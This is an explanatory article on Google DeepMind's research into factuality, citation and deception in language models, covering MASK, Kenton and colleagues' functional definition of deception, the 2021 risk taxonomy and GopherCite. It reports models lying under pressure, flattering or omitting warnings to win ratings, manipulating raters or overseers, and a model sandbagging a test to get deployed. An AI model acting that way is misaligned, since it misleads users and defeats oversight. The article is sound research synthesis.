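# Google DeepMind's research on factuality, grounding and deception

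## The terms, and who did the work

Google DeepMind, based in London, is Google's main artificial-intelligence laboratory. Since 2021 its researchers, along with colleagues at its sister organisation Google Research, have tried to make language models (programs that write text in reply to text) state facts correctly, cite evidence and admit ignorance. Over the same years a partly separate group at the laboratory has studied what it would mean for a model to deceive someone, and how people could find out what a model knows. The two lines of work share much of their vocabulary, but whether progress on one is also progress on the other depends on distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "truthful AI".

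### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that really came next in the training text. Gopher, the model on which DeepMind built much of its early work in this field, had 280 billion parameters, and InfoQ put its training text at 10.5 terabytes.

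Nothing in the procedure compares a statement with the world. From enough text about bridges, a model picks up that a year follows the words "the bridge opened in", and roughly which years are likely. If the year for one particular bridge is missing from its training text, a likely-looking year comes out anyway, in the same assured prose as a correct one. Researchers call such a plausible, confident falsehood a hallucination. (Some also use the word for a summary that adds something its source document lacks, even where the addition is true.)

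One might hope to cure this by cleaning the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that clean text is not enough. Their argument turns the model into a classifier. Take a test in which half the items are valid texts and half are random errors, and count the model as judging a text valid whenever it gives that text a probability above a fixed threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

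error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with those of its training data. Both subtracted terms are usually small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, and pretraining itself tends to keep δ low. So wherever a model cannot tell valid from invalid, it must also generate errors. Spelling has a pattern to learn, and birthdays have none. In a simplified setting the authors derive a rule of thumb: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The opening year of a minor bridge is a fact of the same kind.

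The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining, which developers then train further. The best-known later stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so a wider gap makes the rater more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In *GopherCite*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) used human choices between pairs of answers in this way to retrain Gopher to quote evidence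 for its claims. One of the criteria was how well the evidence supported the answer.

A reward model predicts what raters will prefer, which matches the truth only as far as raters can recognise it. Raters who have the bridge's records will prefer the right year, but those with nothing to check against may well prefer a wrong year stated confidently to "I don't know", and training will then make such errors more common. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback reduces hallucination in practice, but they point to a similar distortion in the tests developers use to choose between models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention (declining to answer), so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything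 and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

As a remedy, they propose deducting points for wrong answers, as school exams have long done, but stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses L points, a model that is right with probability p expects to score p − L(1 − p) by guessing, which is above zero only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 75%.

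### Truth, support and belief

All this concerns whether a model's statements are true. One can also ask whether a source supports them and whether the model believes them.

In this field, factuality means that a model's statements agree with the facts about the world. Grounding means basing an answer on a supplied or retrieved document, so that the document supports the answer. Attribution, a related term, means that a reader can confirm that a named source supports a statement, whether or not the source is right. Honesty means that what a model says matches what it knows or believes. Deception is, roughly, causing a false belief in a way that serves the deceiver's ends, though definitions differ on whether it must be intentional.

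*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful system as one whose statements match the world, and an honest system as one whose statements match its own beliefs. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark whose questions often invite popular misconceptions, applies a strict standard of truthfulness. Only literal truth counts, so a claim that Libras have friendly personalities is false regardless of what astrologers believe. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. The benchmark therefore scores informativeness as well.

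Belief is harder to define in a machine. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. This is a working definition, which leaves aside whether models believe things as people do.

Suppose a bridge opened in 1931. The county engineer's report gives that year, but a guidebook misprints it as 1913. No source gives any other date. A visitor asks a language model when the bridge opened.

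| Year the model states | Source it quotes | Its answer to neutral questions | True? | Backed by the source? | Believed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | engineer's report | 1931 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1931 | engineer's report | 1934 | yes | yes | no |
| 1931 | none | 1931 | yes | no | yes |
| 1931 | none | 1934 | yes | no | no |
| 1913 | guidebook | 1913 | no | yes | yes |
| 1913 | guidebook | 1931 | no | yes | no |
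| 1934 | none | 1934 | no | no | yes |
| 1934 | none | 1931 | no | no | no |

If a model wrongly answers "1934" however the question is asked, it has made a sincere error. The error is no reason to suspect deception, and better training data or a search engine might correct it.

An answer taken from the guidebook is false but well sourced. The quotation is genuine and the page gives 1913, so a checker who compares the answer with the page will pass it. GopherCite had this problem in 2022, when it offered an advertising slogan as evidence. If the model's own settled answer is 1931 and it still reports 1913, that may be a lie, or it may be what the user wanted, since a system told to answer only from the supplied document should report the document's date. Grounding and honesty can conflict here even when nobody has done anything wrong, though a careful system would mention that the two dates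 differ.

Now suppose that a tour company plans a centenary for 2031 and instructs the model to convince visitors that the bridge opened in 1931. When asked neutrally, the model always answers 1934. It tells a visitor 1931, which happens to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement that one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. The statement need not actually be false. In the standard illustration, from Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery, believing that the comrade they want is elsewhere, but the comrade is hiding there. The prisoner lied, although he did not deceive them about the hiding place. If the model's behaviour amounts to an intention at all, it lied to the visitor in the same sense,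 even though its answer would pass a factual test.

The table leaves out two cases. In the first, a model asked the same question three times may answer 1929, 1934 and 1938. It then has no settled belief to be honest about, and its answer is a confabulation, an arbitrary error that tends to change when the question is repeated. In the second, the model says nothing false. Asked whether the bridge was open by 1930, it might reply that engineers began work on it in 1928. If that is true, is supported by the report and matches what the model believes, the reply passes on all three counts, but the visitor may still come away with the wrong idea. Philosophers call this misleading rather than lying. Deception therefore includes more than lying, which is one reason DeepMind researchers and their co-authors later tried to define it formally, in terms of what an agent intends.

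Ren and colleagues set out to measure only lying. For each of 1,500 examples, they pressured the model to assert something false, asked it about the same fact neutrally three times, and compared the answers. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but to be less honest (−0.60). Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lied in 48.4% of examples. Newer systems have since replaced these models, and because the test applied deliberate pressure, the scores don't measure how often a model lies in ordinary use. The results do show that a developer can improve accuracy for years without improving honesty.

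The method can miss some deception because it treats the neutral answer as candid. A model that gave the same false answer in both settings would count as merely mistaken. The method also does not test for intention, which the researchers built into the scenarios instead.

These difficulties led Evans and colleagues to recommend truth rather than honesty as the first standard for AI, since one can check a statement against the world without settling what a machine believes. They also saw a loophole in honesty. If training rewards falsehoods and penalises only lies, it may favour a system that comes to believe the falsehoods. But a truth standard requires someone to know the truth. That is easy for the year a bridge was built, but may be impossible for a claim beyond the competence of every available checker, and much of the safety interest in honesty starts from such cases. Evans and colleagues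 recognise this problem, and their suggestions include some analogue of a lie detector, which would again depend on what the system believes.

### DeepMind, Google Research and the safety team

DeepMind was founded in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, according to Daily Research News' *Google Merges DeepMind and Brain AI Units* (2023). For the next nine years Google had a second large AI group, the Brain team, inside Google Research in the United States. The Next Web described the two groups as internal rivals, and they sometimes worked on the same problem in parallel. Menick and colleagues noted that others at Google had just connected their own conversational model, LaMDA, to Google Search.

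On 20 April 2023 Google DeepMind (2023) announced that DeepMind and Brain had become a single unit under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Google Research, which had included Brain, continued under James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president. A paper published under DeepMind's name before the merger therefore comes from the London company. On later papers, "Google Research" refers to an organisation outside Google DeepMind, though some of them carry both names.

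The structure changed again in 2026. In August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Google's chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Later that month DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared the team would lose its independence.

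An AI safety agenda is a research group's account of how advanced AI could cause serious harm, together with the work the group has chosen to prevent it. The agenda sets priorities, so research can be good science or improve a product and still contribute little to it.

The Google DeepMind agenda most relevant here is that of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) lists three main bets, none of them factuality: helping people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, testing models for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside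 a model. Under collaborations, it lists a method for detecting made-up answers, which Sebastian Farquhar of the team developed with outside co-authors and published in *Nature*. Other teams at Google had taken up the method. Much of the work on intention and deception also involved outside researchers, through a group that studies the incentives of AI systems. The paper lists the team's study of whether one can read a model's beliefs from its internal activity under "emerging topics".

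By July 2026, the agenda included fact-checking. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list a study of how AI assistance can help human raters verify a model's factual claims. They classify it as oversight work because checking a hard claim is a small-scale version of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor.

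## How DeepMind's 2021 papers classed misinformation and deception

In March 2021, six DeepMind researchers published *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper on what could go wrong with AI systems that act only by writing text. That December, a group of 23, including four of the six, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a catalogue of the harms that language models could do. Both papers deal with false statements but classify them differently. Kenton and colleagues asked what a system's designers had accidentally trained it to do, while Weidinger and colleagues asked what happens to the people who read the output.

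### Mistakes in the specification

Kenton and colleagues disputed the view that an AI system that can only talk (a "language agent") has little power to do serious harm, partly because it might persuade a person to give it more powers. Most earlier research on making AI systems behave as people want (alignment) had assumed a system that takes actions on someone's behalf, often physical ones, such as a cleaning robot.

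"Alignment of Language Agents" covers only accidental design errors, where the system a designer builds differs from the one they intended. It excludes malicious use, users who misunderstand an answer, and users who trust the system too much. That leaves three places where a designer can make a mistake.

One source of falsehoods is the training data. Text collected from the web contains factual errors, so a model can learn falsehoods even if it learns its training text perfectly. GPT-3's developers filtered their web text by how closely it resembled a higher-quality collection, which only partly solved the problem. Kenton and colleagues also expected that models' own output would soon end up in later training sets and make later models more confident of whatever earlier ones had written.

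The training process can be at fault even when the data are good. If a system's answers influence the events it has to predict, training may favour self-fulfilling answers because they make prediction easier. For example, a forecast of a bank run could help to start one.

The last source of trouble is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. When asked which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, GPT-3 named some, as if the question made sense. Including examples of sensible replies to nonsense in the prompt fixed that case, but GPT-3 still gave nonsense answers to many other nonsense questions.

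### A definition from animal signals

Any of these mistakes might produce a system that deceives people without anyone wanting it to. This had already happened on a small scale in 2017, when Mike Lewis and colleagues trained negotiating agents against copies of themselves and the agents learned to deceive, though no one had designed them to.

For a definition, Kenton and colleagues went to biology. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, had set three conditions for a deceptive signal, and the DeepMind paper altered only the first. With a language agent as the sender and a person as the receiver, the conditions are:

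1. The person registers something, Y, from the agent. Y may be the agent's failure to send a signal.
2. The person responds in a way that (a) benefits the agent and (b) would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not true in this case.

The biologists' example is an alarm call. Animals usually give the call (Y) when a predator is near (X), and those that hear it flee. If an animal calls when there is no predator, and gains from the others' flight, it has deceived them. The call's meaning depends on when animals usually give it and how listeners react, so an observer can apply the definition without knowing what the caller had in mind. Deception also requires signals to be mostly reliable, because animals would not flee from a call that meant nothing.

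An earlier definition, by Mitchell in 1986, did not require that the deceiver benefit. Under it, an animal that mistook a shadow for a hawk would have counted as a deceiver, and Searcy and Nowicki added the benefit condition to rule out such errors. Kenton and colleagues kept the condition because designers can test for benefit and remove it. A system may produce false statements for many reasons, including chance, and designers cannot eliminate them all. But designers choose the training objective, so they can check whether a person's response benefits the system under that objective, and change the objective if it does. Biologists define benefit as reproductive success, which is much harder to measure.

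Benefit could mean a lower loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces), a higher reward, or success at whatever goal the trained system appears to pursue outside its training conditions, which may differ from the goal its designers set. The paper understates how much this choice matters. If benefit means lower loss, a model that has only been pretrained can hardly deceive anyone, because readers' reactions don't affect its loss unless its answers influence its future training data. Once developers train the model on human ratings, readers' reactions directly affect its reward.

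The definition leaves out intention. Biologists call this functional deception, as opposed to intentional deception, in which the sender means to create a false belief. Searcy and Nowicki considered the mental state largely irrelevant, because a false alarm has the same harms and benefits whether or not the caller can form an intention. The difficulty for Kenton and colleagues was that nobody knew how to express an AI system's intentions mathematically, or would know whether to trust the system's own account of them.

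Their one change, the clause on silence, reverses a deliberate choice by the biologists Searcy and Nowicki, who imagine an animal that calls when it finds more food than it can eat and keeps quiet about smaller finds. Other animals would like to hear about the smaller finds too, but Searcy and Nowicki don't count the silence as deception, because it breaks no convention and rivals have no further duty to each other. People do expect an AI assistant to cooperate. Suppose an assistant reviewing a contract doesn't mention a damaging term because users give higher ratings to cheerful reviews. The user signs the contract and rates the review highly. Under the amended definition, the assistant's silence about the term counts as deception.

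### Praise, kindness and chance

An assistant whose developers use ratings as its reward might tell a user that a weak short story is ready for publication. The user then sends the story to a magazine and gives the reply top marks. The user's response raises the assistant's reward and would make sense if the story were good, but it isn't. This meets all the conditions for deception, regardless of what is going on inside the model.

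The praise would still count as deception if it were meant kindly, perhaps because the user was about to give up writing, since the definition doesn't depend on whether the receiver is better or worse off. Kenton and colleagues accept that white lies count. They would rather know when an AI's statements are untrue, and they think a system can usually help people without deceiving them. Oddly, though, a white lie must still benefit the agent, so one that earned no reward would count only as an error, even if the model showed every sign of knowing the statement was false.

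Random errors seem easier to classify. If a model happens to give the wrong opening year for a bridge, and the reader's response does not advance the model's objective, the answer is an error under the definition. But if a rater who cannot check the year rewards the confident answer, the mistake meets every condition for deception, even if the model believes the answer according to Ren and colleagues' test.

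So the functional definition counts some sincere errors as deception. That is defensible to an engineer, because both deception and flattery are fixed by changing what the model is rewarded for. The definition is much less useful for determining whether a model is stating something it knows to be false.

Kenton and colleagues define manipulation separately. An agent manipulates a person if its message gets them to respond in a way that benefits the agent, and does this by bypassing their rational deliberation, giving them a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or pressuring them with the threat of a penalty. Again, the agent need not intend anything. Flattery could be manipulative even when the compliments are true. The definition also covers graphic warnings about smoking and jokes that rely on a false expectation, and Kenton and colleagues concede that it may be too broad. For security reasons,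 they prefer to know about all such behaviour and decide afterwards which of it is harmful. They worry most that an agent might manipulate the people who rate it into giving better ratings, or persuade an overseer to let it use the internet freely.

The papers offered few remedies. Human feedback can discourage deception only where the rater sees through it. In a summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), prolonged training against a reward model eventually produced summaries that people rated poorly despite their high reward-model scores. One possible remedy was debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Kenton and colleagues suggested that debaters might need to look up and cite evidence to refute a lie. They also saw a danger in any scheme that rewards a system for convincing people, because people sometimes accept a simple lie more readily than a complicated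 truth. The same danger applies to quoted evidence if the reward depends on whether a rater finds it convincing.

### Misinformation as a kind of harm

DeepMind released the December catalogue together with papers on Gopher and on RETRO, a model that looks up passages in a large text database to improve its predictions. Work on the catalogue had begun in autumn 2020, before Kenton and colleagues published their paper. The catalogue describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of sensitive information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like conversation, and effects on jobs, creative work and the environment.

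Weidinger and colleagues attribute misinformation to models that give high probability to false, misleading or poor-quality text. Its harms include bad medical and legal advice, encouragement to act unethically, and a loss of shared trust in information. They distinguish it from disinformation, which a person creates in order to mislead, and list disinformation under malicious use.

They trace misinformation to the way models learn. Novels and jokes contain statements that no one meant as fact, and a model may repeat them in the wrong setting. A model can also learn falsehoods from purely factual text. From "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", it may conclude that "Leila owns a cat" is a likely sentence. Some sentences are true only at a certain time, as "Obama is president" was, or from a certain speaker, and the text often lacks that context. A true sentence can also look almost the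 same as its denial. A 2020 study had found that ELMo and BERT could not reliably tell "birds can fly" from "birds cannot fly", though both models were small even by 2021 standards. The claim that models can learn falsehoods from factual text has held up better, and a proof by Kalai and colleagues supports it.

Weidinger and colleagues also argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it. They offer no measurements. The more accurate model makes one-fiftieth as many errors, so if each error that someone believes does equal harm, people would have to rely on it more than fifty times as often before it did more harm in total. That could happen with a product that hundreds of millions of people use, or where users stop checking answers about medicine. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure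 of harm. In *Language modelling at scale*, DeepMind's announcement of the three papers, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) acknowledged that existing benchmarks could not assess misinformation that people trust, and called for closer study of how people interact with models.

In the peer-reviewed version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (2022), Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues suggested more specific remedies. These were making models give references for their statements, letting them draw on a separate collection of documents, updating them as facts change, and having them return a blank response on sensitive subjects. They also listed larger models as helpful, but doubted that size would be enough. Most of these measures improve the information behind an answer or let a reader check it. None of them changes what the system gains from a reader's response, which was Kenton and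 colleagues' main remedy.

### One false statement, two classifications

The two schemes often put the same behaviour in different places.

| Behaviour | Kenton and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A chance error that earns the model nothing | error | misinformation |
| A confident wrong answer that raters reward | deception | misinformation |
| Leaving out a warning because raters dislike warnings | deception | misinformation |
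| A bluff that an agent learns in order to win a negotiation | deception | harm from human-like conversation |
| Fake news that a user asks for | outside the paper's scope | malicious use |

One sentence in the December paper nearly merged the categories. It suggested that when a model's output causes a false belief in a user, this "may be best understood as 'deception'", and cited Kenton and colleagues. But their definition requires that the agent benefit. Without that condition, every error that someone believes would count as deception, which is why Searcy and Nowicki had added the condition. The 2022 version drops the word "deception" from that sentence, although its overview of misinformation still mentions "deceiving a person".

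The later division between factuality and deception research therefore already appears in 2021, more in how the papers classed risks than in who worked on them. Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that they expected to depend on capabilities several years away. For some of these they referred readers to Kenton and colleagues' March paper, although it was meant to cover existing systems as well. Similarly, the December announcement presented retrieval as a way to trace a model's output to its sources and mentioned debate separately, among methods that use communication for safety. Citing evidence was the main overlap between the two approaches, though Kenton and colleagues wanted it to help people catch lies and Weidinger and colleagues wanted it to make answers more accurate.

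Other researchers used the two schemes separately. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used the Weidinger taxonomy as its starting framework, with misinformation as a class of its own. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, adopted the functional definition, citing Kenton and colleagues. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also defined deception without reference to intention, and distinguished it from hallucination.

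The functional definition is too wide for some purposes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a scale from research on animals, which runs from camouflage, through innate or learned deceptive habits, to complex or tactical deception. The paper targets only tactical deception, because many of the strategic risks lie there. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test because it reasons that a low score will get it deployed. An assistant that has only learned a habit of flattery from its ratings would probably fall outside the paper's scope, though it deceives its users by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

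## GopherCite: answers supported by quotes

Weidinger and colleagues suggested making models give references as one remedy for misinformation. GopherCite, which DeepMind announced in March 2022, is a version of Gopher retrained to answer questions briefly and quote a passage from a web page as evidence. When the researchers asked the original Gopher how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, it listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, but Lake Placid did not host the 1936 games. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gave 1932 and 1980. Menick and colleagues used the two answers in their announcement to show that a quote lets a reader check an answer in seconds.

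Quotes also help raters, who often can't tell whether an unsupported claim is true. Geoffrey Irving, who supervised the project with Nat McAleese, said in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022) that GopherCite was also a step towards debate between AI systems. An argument must eventually rest on facts that a human judge can check, and quotes let the judge check more of them. GopherCite was therefore a safety project from the start, as well as an attempt to reduce errors.

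### From a question to a quoted answer

The system sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and takes up to ten results. It extracts the text of each page and keeps the part around the snippet Google returned, because the model can read only a few thousand tokens at once. Gopher then writes a batch of candidate answers (16 or 64 in the main tests), using one document for each answer and cycling through the documents. A separate reward model scores the candidates, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

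As Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, each candidate is a single string of text with three parts: a claim, the title of a document and a quote from it. Reserved combinations of punctuation mark where each part begins and ends. Gopher writes from left to right, so the probability of a candidate is a product of two factors:

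P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents).

In other words, the model writes its answer first and then a quote to go with it.

Language models easily garble quotations, so a small control program tracks which part of its output the model is writing. The program allows any token in the claim. Once the model opens a quote, the program blocks every token that would depart from the text of the documents. For example, if the only document contains the words "hosted the Games in 1932 and 1980" and the model has quoted as far as "in", it can continue with "1932" but not "1936". This method, called constrained sampling, guarantees that the quoted words appear in the documents. People must still judge whether the source is right and whether the quoted passage supports the claim.

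The quote may also have had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, and Menick and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not try to ensure a connection. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested to Irving that the training seemed to reward the model for making up convincing evidence for an answer it had already given. Irving replied that the system at least has access to the document when it answers. He thought that finding out where an answer really came from would require interpretability tools, which his team had not yet applied to GopherCite.

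*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) later gave this problem a name, calling a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. A model that already knows the capital of Germany can answer from memory and attach any document that agrees, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the faithfulness of citations as a critical assumption that nobody has verified. According to *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), the developers of three recent search agents reported answer quality but not how many citations were faithful. This matters little to someone who only wants to check a claim, since a genuine supporting passage is equally useful however the model chose it. But readers can't take the quote as evidence of what the model believes or why it gave its answer.

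### Training on ratings

No good collection of answers in this format existed, so the researchers made one. They put a few worked examples in Gopher's prompt, used it to generate tens of thousands of answers, and asked contractors to pick out the good ones. About 5,000 of these became the training set for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. The researchers stopped this stage early, after 60 steps of 128 examples each, to keep as much as possible of the original model's variety and general ability. By then, the model copied quotes perfectly about 75% of the time even without the control program.

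Raters then compared answers in pairs. They marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question in conversation. They also marked whether it was supported, meaning the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. If they needed more information, or knew the answer was false, they were supposed to mark it unsupported. Finally, they chose the answer they preferred.

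Raters judged whether an answer was plausible and whether its quote supported it, and an answer could meet one criterion but not the other. GopherCite correctly answered "Castleford" when asked about a West Yorkshire town on the river Aire with a rugby league team, but raters marked the answer unsupported because the quote mentioned only the rugby team. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does. The quote supported this word for word, but raters marked the answer implausible because it didn't explain why.

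The training data came from 113 raters who had agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test judgements. Irving told Filan that even writing the instructions was a research task, and that results improved each time the team went back to the raters and revised the process.

The reward model was a smaller model related to Gopher, with 7 billion parameters. It was trained on 33,242 pairs of answers to predict which one in each pair a rater would prefer, and whether an answer was both supported and plausible. The researchers constructed 5,817 of the pairs themselves from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, by turning its supported and refuted claims into good and bad answers. Like the raters, the reward model was given the question, the answer, the title and the quote, but not the rest of the page, so neither could detect whether the next paragraph contradicted the quote.

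The team used the reward model in two ways. The first was reranking, where Gopher writes many answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing Gopher. The second was reinforcement learning, which updates Gopher using the reward model's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model. Raters then judged the improved model's answers, and the team used those ratings in the next round of training. The team ran this cycle four times for short answers and twice more for long ones.

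### Results on ordinary questions

The main tests used two sets of real questions. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, which usually have a short factual answer. ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum, "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations.

Menick and colleagues used small subsets of Natural Questions and ELI5. They removed Natural Questions items whose question, answer or source page also appeared in the training set, which left 307, and reported results on the 115 for which raters had judged an answer from every system. For ELI5, they kept questions whose top Reddit answer included a link and was neither very long nor very short, drew 150 at random, and reported on 121. They noted that this filter favoured well-posed questions that a source could answer. Several raters judged each answer, and a tied vote counted as a failure.

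| Method | Natural Questions: supported and plausible | ELI5: supported and plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with reranking | 74.8% (best of 64) | 66.9% (best of 16) |
| The dataset's own answer and evidence | 83.5% | none available |

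On Natural Questions, the best version of GopherCite satisfied raters on 92 questions, and the dataset's own "gold" answers satisfied them on 96. This gap is well within the margin of error of about six percentage points either way at 90% confidence. Raters rejected the gold answers about one time in six, so probably no system could have achieved a perfect score. FiD-DPR, a leading question-answering system of the time, scored 58.3% when the researchers presented one of its retrieved passages as evidence. When they paired the correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia page, the score was only 3.5%, which shows that raters were paying attention to the evidence.

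ELI5 has no gold answers with evidence, so raters compared GopherCite's answers with the top Reddit answers. They preferred GopherCite's 42.9% of the time, with ties counting as half.

The best scores are probably slightly too high. The researchers reported the best of 64 on one set and the best of 16 on the other because those settings had received the best ratings on the same questions.

Reinforcement learning improved the model's first answer on both Natural Questions and ELI5. Once the researchers added reranking, however, it did worse than plain supervised tuning on Natural Questions. They suggested two reasons. First, reinforcement learning makes a model repeat whatever has scored well, and picking the best of 64 answers achieves little if they are nearly all the same. Second, they had used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions during reinforcement learning, which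 pushed the model towards long explanations. On ELI5, reinforcement learning did better than supervised tuning however many candidates the system chose from.

The two methods differ by six questions on Natural Questions, which could be chance. But *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had recently reported a similar result for OpenAI's own citing system. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to the supervised version's answers 68% of the time, but preferred the answers from reinforcement learning only 58% of the time. The OpenAI researchers also pointed to lost variety, and added that reinforcement learning may have been better at exploiting the reward model's mistakes, since the reward model had learned mostly from answers produced in other ways.

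### Declining to answer

GopherCite can also reply "I don't know", which it does when even its best candidate answer falls below a minimum reward score set by the operator. Raising the minimum leads to fewer answers, and better ones if the scores reflect quality. When GopherCite attempted 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that were supported and plausible rose from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5. The reward score was also a better guide to which questions to skip than the probability Gopher gave to its answer.

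Skipping some questions improves GopherCite's accuracy but also loses good answers. Out of 100 questions from Natural Questions, GopherCite gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it attempts them all. If it attempts 70 and gets 90% of them right by the raters' standard, it gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so it loses 17 good answers and avoids 13 bad ones. Skipping 30 questions at random would be much worse, because it would lose 24 good answers and avoid only 6 bad ones.

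Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm a bad answer does. Under the penalty scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, this threshold improves the score once the deduction for a bad answer exceeds 17/13, or about 1.3 points. The deduction for a bad medical answer would surely be larger than that. On ELI5, where GopherCite makes more mistakes, the same calculation gives 11 good answers lost and 19 bad ones avoided, so abstaining improves the score even when the deduction is only 0.6 points.

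The 90% figure is higher than the gold answers' 83.5%, but the gold answers covered every question. Menick and colleagues left open how well people would do if they could also skip the questions they found hardest.

The reward score predicts whether a rater will approve of an answer and its quote, so a low score doesn't mean that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. GopherCite may decline a question that Gopher could have answered from memory, because the search turned up nothing suitable to quote. A wrong answer may also score highly if its quote is convincing. The score is still useful to a reader as a measure of the quality of the evidence.

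### Supported but false

The raters' verdicts don't measure how many of the answers were true. When Filan asked Irving how many of the supported and plausible answers were correct, Irving did not think the team had computed a good estimate, though he expected false ones to be quite infrequent. The announcement had nevertheless described the 80% as questions that GopherCite answered correctly, with satisfactory evidence. The share of correct answers could be lower than 80%, because some supported answers are false, or higher, because some unsupported answers, like "Castleford", are true.

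The researchers used *TruthfulQA* to see how often a supported answer could still be false. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, and aim to draw out what its creators call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. For example, people often write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so a model that imitates its training text more closely becomes more likely to repeat the claim. By contrast, when GPT-3 answered 14812 to 1241 × 123, which is 152,643, the error was a failure to learn, and a better model should get it right.

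The benchmark's creators tested draft questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions. Drawing on this experience, they wrote 380 more without testing them. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions. The best of the original models did so for 58%, and within each family the largest models were generally the least truthful. When the creators changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, which suggests that the misconceptions, rather than the wording, had made the larger models less truthful.

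This test counts evasive answers as true, which can inflate a model's truthfulness score. From the smallest version of GPT-3 to the largest, the share of answers that were true fell from 37.0% to 20.4%, but the share that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14.2% to 18.2%. The smallest version scored higher on truthfulness partly because more of its true answers were uninformative.

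Two groups of raters judged GopherCite's answers to the TruthfulQA questions. One group saw the answers with their quotes and rated them in the usual way. The other saw the answers without quotes, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether they were true and informative. The answers came from the supervised model, with the best of 16 chosen for each question.

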